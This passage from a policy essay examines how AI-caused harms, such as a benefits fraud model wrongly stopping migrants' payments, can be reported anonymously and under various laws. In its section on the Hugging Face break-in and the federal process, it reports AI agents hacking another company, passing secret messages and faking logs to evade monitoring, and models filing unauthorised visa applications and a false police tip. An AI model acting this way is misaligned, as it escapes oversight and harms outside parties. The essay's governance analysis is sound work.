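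Reports from similar places may help estimate harm that goes unreported. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) uses the fact that floods usually affect neighbouring areas together. If people report flooding on several streets but not on the one between them, that street may have flooded without anyone reporting it. Similarly, if five benefits offices use the same model on similar claimants and only one receives no reports from migrants, the charity has a good reason to start its outreach there. But there may be no reports because staff at that office catch the model's mistakes.

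### Group data and anonymity

All of these methods require the charity to know which group each reporter belongs to, and every question about group membership makes an anonymous reporter easier to identify.

A few ordinary facts can identify someone because the possible combinations multiply. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes a list of 54,805 voters in five ZIP codes (US postal areas). Two genders, five ZIP codes and 100 years of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, far more than the number of voters, so many voters shared their combination with no one else on the list. Sweeney estimated that gender, ZIP code and birth date were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used a later census and put the figure at 63%.

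Asking reporters more questions about themselves makes them easier to identify. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) found that date of birth, local area, marital status and gender singled out 78.7% of about three million people. It estimated that 15 such facts would single out 99.98% of people in Massachusetts.

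Minorities are easier to identify because fewer people resemble them. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* reports that the Pittsburgh area has about 70,000 women aged 25 to 29 but only 6,500 Black women of that age. A benefits office deals with far fewer people. If it stopped 35 payments in March, 10 of them to migrants, and only one of those migrants was a woman over 60, a caseworker could find her file knowing only the month and her sex, age group and migrant status.

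Less precise answers make people harder to identify. According to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, gender and date of birth single out about 53% of Americans when combined with their town, but 18% when combined with their county. A year of birth, a state and a gender can match a very large number of people. *Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* cites an estimate that 157,681 people matched the geneticist Craig Venter on all three.

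A charity could therefore ask for an age band instead of a date of birth, and whether someone is a migrant instead of their nationality. But broad categories can make harm to a smaller group harder to detect. Suppose migrants are 20% of claimants, a quarter of those migrants come from one country, and the model harms people from that country three times as often as everyone else. The relative risk is about 2.7 for people from that country but only 1.4 for migrants as a whole. With equal reporting, a charity using a threshold of 1.75 would detect the harm if it tested that country separately, but not if it tested only migrants as a whole. The charity should decide which groups it has reason to test and ask only about those.

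Making the questions optional would reassure some people, but blank answers can distort the result. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025), a study of late and missing race data in health records, recommends planning how to follow up with people who do not respond. It also warns that organisations could get better audit results because of late data, deliberately or not. If frightened migrants are the most likely to leave the question blank, the charity will undercount them both because they report less and because it cannot tell that some reports are theirs.

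The written account can identify someone even if the tick boxes do not. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models can work out who wrote supposedly anonymous text from details mentioned in passing. The over-representation test needs only the reporter's group and the order in which reports arrived, so it can run without the account. The charity could store the group answers in a separate file without names, dates or case details, and shuffle each batch of reports before adding it, so that nobody could match the two files by their order. It could then run the test once per batch, though the alarm would come slightly later.

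Published totals can also reveal individual records. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), researchers used published tables to reconstruct exactly the individual records of the 16 residents of an Alabama census block. The extent of the risk is disputed. Census Bureau researchers had claimed that someone with a good outside list of names could identify 179 million people this way. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that many different sets of records could produce the same tables, so a match might name the wrong person.

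The example of the 16 residents is more relevant to a small charity. If the charity published a running total of nine reports from migrants at one office in March and ten in April, the office would know that one migrant had reported in between. If the office had stopped only one migrant's payment that month, it would also know who had reported. The charity could avoid this by combining figures from several offices and updating each published total only after it had risen by at least ten.

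## What the law requires after a report about AI

A charity that finds a suspicious pattern in its reports still needs someone with power over the fraud model to act on it. Most laws on AI incidents set out what companies must tell the authorities, but few require anyone to respond to a person harmed by an AI system.

### A claimant's complaint in the EU

If the benefits office were in an EU country, the claimant could use Article 85 of the EU's AI Act. It allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks whether products comply with the law. The complainant need not be the person harmed, so a migrants' charity could submit its figures without naming any claimants. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply and gives no right to a decision.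 Each authority decides how to handle complaints, including anonymous ones. The European Commission's complaints tool for the public requires a name, but its whistleblower tool for insiders does not.

A more basic problem is that the office may not be breaking the act yet. The act lists systems that help public authorities grant, reduce or withdraw benefits as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A public authority may have until 2030 to make a model it already uses comply.

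One of the postponed duties is to tell people when a high-risk system helped make a decision about them. Without that notice, a claimant who has the right to complain about a model has no way of knowing that one was used.

EU data protection law may be more useful for now. People can complain to a data protection authority about the use of their personal data, and can go to court if they hear nothing about the complaint's progress within three months. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using applicants' nationality in a model that flagged childcare benefit applications as risky. But people normally have to give their name when they complain about the use of their own data.

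### A company's report in the EU

The AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, these are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
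- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report any other serious incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

A model that wrongly stops migrants' payments could breach fundamental rights if the pattern amounts to unlawful discrimination. A single stopped payment would rarely prove that, and the reporting deadline starts only when the provider or the office becomes aware of the incident. The duty to report therefore depends on someone having compared the cases first. Article 73 has not been postponed, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have, so it will probably have little effect before December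 2027.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025.

### Public reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 created a channel that the public can use as well as companies. Both can report a "critical safety incident", which must be one of the following:

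- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

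The law, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The office must review developers' reports but "may review" those from the public, and it does not have to reply to anyone.

A report must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require the sender's name. The state's portal, Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, lets people submit reports "confidentially", which does not guarantee anonymity.

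Outsiders will learn little from the reports. According to CalMatters (2025), they are exempt from public records requests, and the state can share them with legislators and the governor but may first remove what companies call trade secrets. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so a report from the public that it never reviews will not appear in the total.

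The claimant's case falls well outside SB 53. The law covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and a fraud-scoring model needs a tiny fraction of that. Wrongly stopped payments also do not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. CalMatters notes that the law leaves out systems that governments use to score people and that can lead to fraud accusations or denied services.

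Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident and also lets the public report incidents. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The text of the New York State Senate bill, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, but doesn't give individuals a right to sue. The state again has to review developers' reports but not the public's.

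The narrow scope is partly deliberate. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about the risks of advanced AI before deciding on further rules. They also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and events in the law's first year support this.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found and were using a message board without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

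Most of the definition clearly does not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The clause on deception is harder to rule out, because the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to evade monitoring. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests designed to elicit deception does not apply. But the state would also have to find that the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The company makes this judgement first, because it decides whether to file a report.

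OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not a wrongly stopped payment.

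State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, broader bill would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, and nobody can test the claim. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

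In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), though it is less clear that it had to. The EU's definition covers an attack on another company's computers only if the attack seriously harms property or disrupts critical infrastructure. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be partly responsible, and wants the authorities to interpret the duty in light of its purpose.

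A company can still face legal action over an incident it did not have to report. California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state knew about the attack because OpenAI had disclosed it. A benefits office that did not know its model was making mistakes, or chose not to check for them, would have nothing to disclose.

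### The federal process

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this "not optional", but its statement did not explain what would happen to a company that refused (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of designing the process, later threatened uncooperative companies with measures including export controls, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

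The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force had 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance, which defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. Companies can also report near misses. The Hugging Face break-in would fit this definition much more easily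 than California's.

Companies use the process to report to officials, and the plans announced so far include no form for the public. Yet people outside the companies can be affected without knowing that AI was involved. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police learned where the tip came from only when the company told them in early October.

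Congress could replace this process with a law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a June draft, would have the Commerce Secretary decide which models it covers and receive reports about them.

### China's complaint channels

In China, interim rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to provide a convenient way to complain, publish their procedures and response times, handle complaints promptly and tell people the result. Rules on recommendation algorithms contain a similar duty. A person does not have to show that the harm was serious, and can also complain to the authorities.

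These rules come closer than SB 53 to what the claimant needs because they require a reply. But the company judges complaints about its own service, and the reply doesn't have to include a remedy. Other Chinese rules require online services to verify users' identities, so the company will often know who is complaining.

The claimant could not use the generative AI rules against a benefits office's fraud model because the model is not a service that generates content for the public. The rules also exempt systems that a developer has not released to the public, so a break-in during internal testing would not require the developer to provide a complaint channel.

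### Complaints that companies have to answer

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has run a more demanding system since 2011. A company normally has 15 days to respond to a complaint that the bureau forwards, or up to 60 in complicated cases. The customer can then read the response and comment on it. The bureau also publishes complaints with personal details removed, and includes the customer's description if the customer agrees.

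Customers do not have to know what went wrong inside the company to complain. For example, someone whose bank closed their account because of a faulty model could complain about the closure. The table compares this system with the AI rules.

| Route | Who may report | Can the sender be anonymous? | What qualifies | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Depends on the authority | A suspected breach of the act | The authority must consider the complaint, with no deadline for a reply |
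| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | Providers, who must report | No | A serious incident | Under Article 73, the authority must act within seven days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers, who must report; the public | The law does not require a name; the portal promises confidentiality | A critical safety incident | The state must review developers' reports only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers, who must report; the public | The law does not require a name | A critical safety incident | The state must review developers' reports only |
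| US federal process | AI companies | No | Breaches, hacks and other incidents involving advanced models | Still under development |
| China's generative AI rules | The public | Often not, because of identity checks | Any complaint about the service | The company |
| CFPB | Customers and their representatives | No; the company learns the name | A problem with a financial product | The company, usually within 15 days |

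A duty to respond does not guarantee a fair result. In *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, Charlotte Haendler and Rawley Heimer found that complaints to the CFPB from low-income and Black neighbourhoods were about 30% less likely to end in financial compensation. The gap was small under President Obama and widened under President Trump. They attribute the widening to companies expecting a more lenient regulator, not to a change in the quality of complaints. They compared postal areas, so they could not tell how companies treated each individual. But the result fits the later contrast between Equifax, which kept correcting errors under an enforceable agreement, and Experian, which almost stopped.

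It is harder to show that complaints lead to enforcement. The bureau uses them to help choose which companies to examine, but it also relies on inspections, whistleblowers and other agencies. In 2017 it sued Navient, a student loan company that had drawn thousands of complaints. Navient agreed in 2024 to pay $120 million, most of it for borrowers, and to stay out of most federal student loan servicing. The complaints probably helped make the case, but the bureau might have sued without them.

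Publishing complaints can put pressure on companies even when the regulator does nothing. In *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh found that after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began to publish mortgage complaints, banks with more complaints in an area lost more mortgage applications there. A benefits claimant cannot switch to another agency, so the pressure would have to come from journalists, legislators or courts.

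The bureau is now much weaker. In 2025 Congress cut its funding cap by almost half, and its new leaders tried to dismiss most of its staff, which led to a long legal dispute. It was still accepting complaints in 2026, but with new warnings and contact checks that may discourage people from filing.

A similar system for public benefits would give the claimant a good chance of a reply, and perhaps the missing payment. It would also send the claimant's name to the office they fear, so forwarding is better suited to people who want a remedy than to those who only want to warn others.

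### Proposals for a broader system

Several research groups have proposed reporting systems with wider scope. They differ most in whose reports they want.

Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University favour adverse event reporting like that for drugs and medical devices. Developers and "downstream users" would send structured reports to help the government notice new risks and adapt its policies. In the benefits example, the downstream user is the office. The claimant neither built the model nor chose to use it, so the system would need to state explicitly that people like the claimant can report too.

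CSET, the Georgetown research centre, proposes that companies be required to report certain incidents, that other organisations and individuals be able to report voluntarily, and that the public have its own easily accessible channel. It argues that each kind of reporting has gaps when used alone, and cites American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. All reports would include the same basic information, and individual sectors could add to it. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

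The claimant could report through the public channel in CSET's system. A common format would let an analyst compare the claimant's report with others about the same type of decision. But the form would have to accept "I don't know" as an answer to questions about the model.

GovAI, an AI policy think tank, wants companies to report near misses and incidents involving advanced models during training, testing and internal use, to preserve specified data, and to plan how to fix failures. Independent investigators would examine cases that were serious enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose to let outside researchers investigate, but limited them to an 18-day period and asked them not to assess its safeguards. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, well before that period began. A legal right to investigate could have prevented such limits.

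Most of GovAI's proposals would not help the claimant, but the duty to preserve data would be useful for smaller models too. If the benefits office had to keep each version of its fraud model and a record of the model's scores, an investigator could check a complaint that arrived a year later.

Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, object to defining the law's scope by the computing power used to train a model. They would instead judge risk by how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where people use it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The original developer of such a model may never see what others do with it, so Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone who supplies or uses it.

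Matias and Zhang are mainly concerned with AI agents, but their last criterion could also apply to the benefits office. A small model that influences whether thousands of families can pay their rent may deserve more scrutiny than a much larger one that writes advertising slogans.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) describes a public channel in more detail. It suggests a voluntary federal hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not regulate AI companies. The form would allow a lot of information but require very little. Senders could keep their reports confidential by revealing their identity only to the hub's staff. A later version, ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), describes the claimant's case most directly of all these proposals. It explicitly includes people negatively affected by AI and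 lists discrimination among the harms it covers.

### Cost, burden and overlap

Croxton and colleagues estimate that their hub would cost $10–25 million a year. At 100,000 reports a year, about as many as NASA's aviation system has received in recent years, that would be $100 to $250 per report. But they based the estimate on the budgets of two other federal programmes, not on an expected number of reports. A channel open to the whole public could receive far more than NASA does; the CFPB received five million credit reporting complaints in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) responds to concerns about cost by saying that a government can start small, work with partners and expand the system over time. This is a good answer if the first stage includes the public, but if that stage covers only the largest developers, affected people could wait years for the second.

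Sceptics warn that broad mandates could increase companies' compliance costs and risk of lawsuits, according to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*. One answer is to limit mandatory reporting. A supporter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* suggests requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats from biological and other weapons, while keeping reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary.

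This would reduce the burden on companies, but wrongly stopped payments would probably fall into the voluntary part, where the office could ignore them. Reports from the public could fill some of the gap without requiring companies to file anything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that some harms, especially those spread across many people, may be discovered only if the people affected report them.

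Overlap is a reasonable concern when several authorities want a report of the same event. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule. New York's law has a similar provision but also requires a copy of the report. A new federal hub could also duplicate existing lists of software vulnerabilities. Croxton and colleagues argue that those lists are unsuited to harms such as discrimination because they record technical flaws and assess them by cybersecurity standards. By contrast, none of the American AI incident rules in force requires anyone to report a wrongly stopped payment.

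The risk of lawsuits is harder to reduce. Hoefer points out that an honest incident report may record what failed and when the company knew, which is as useful to someone suing the company as to engineers. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements that would protect companies that report candidly and early. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026) describes a federal move in this direction in November, when the task force advised agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months. However, Emergent is a software vendor, so its news page is weak evidence of a change in government policy.

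Such protection could harm the people affected if it went too far. A benefits office might report a faulty model and then refuse to compensate the families whose payments it had stopped. Lawmakers could avoid this by reducing the fine for an office that reports its own mistake, while leaving claimants free to appeal, sue and use their own reports as evidence.
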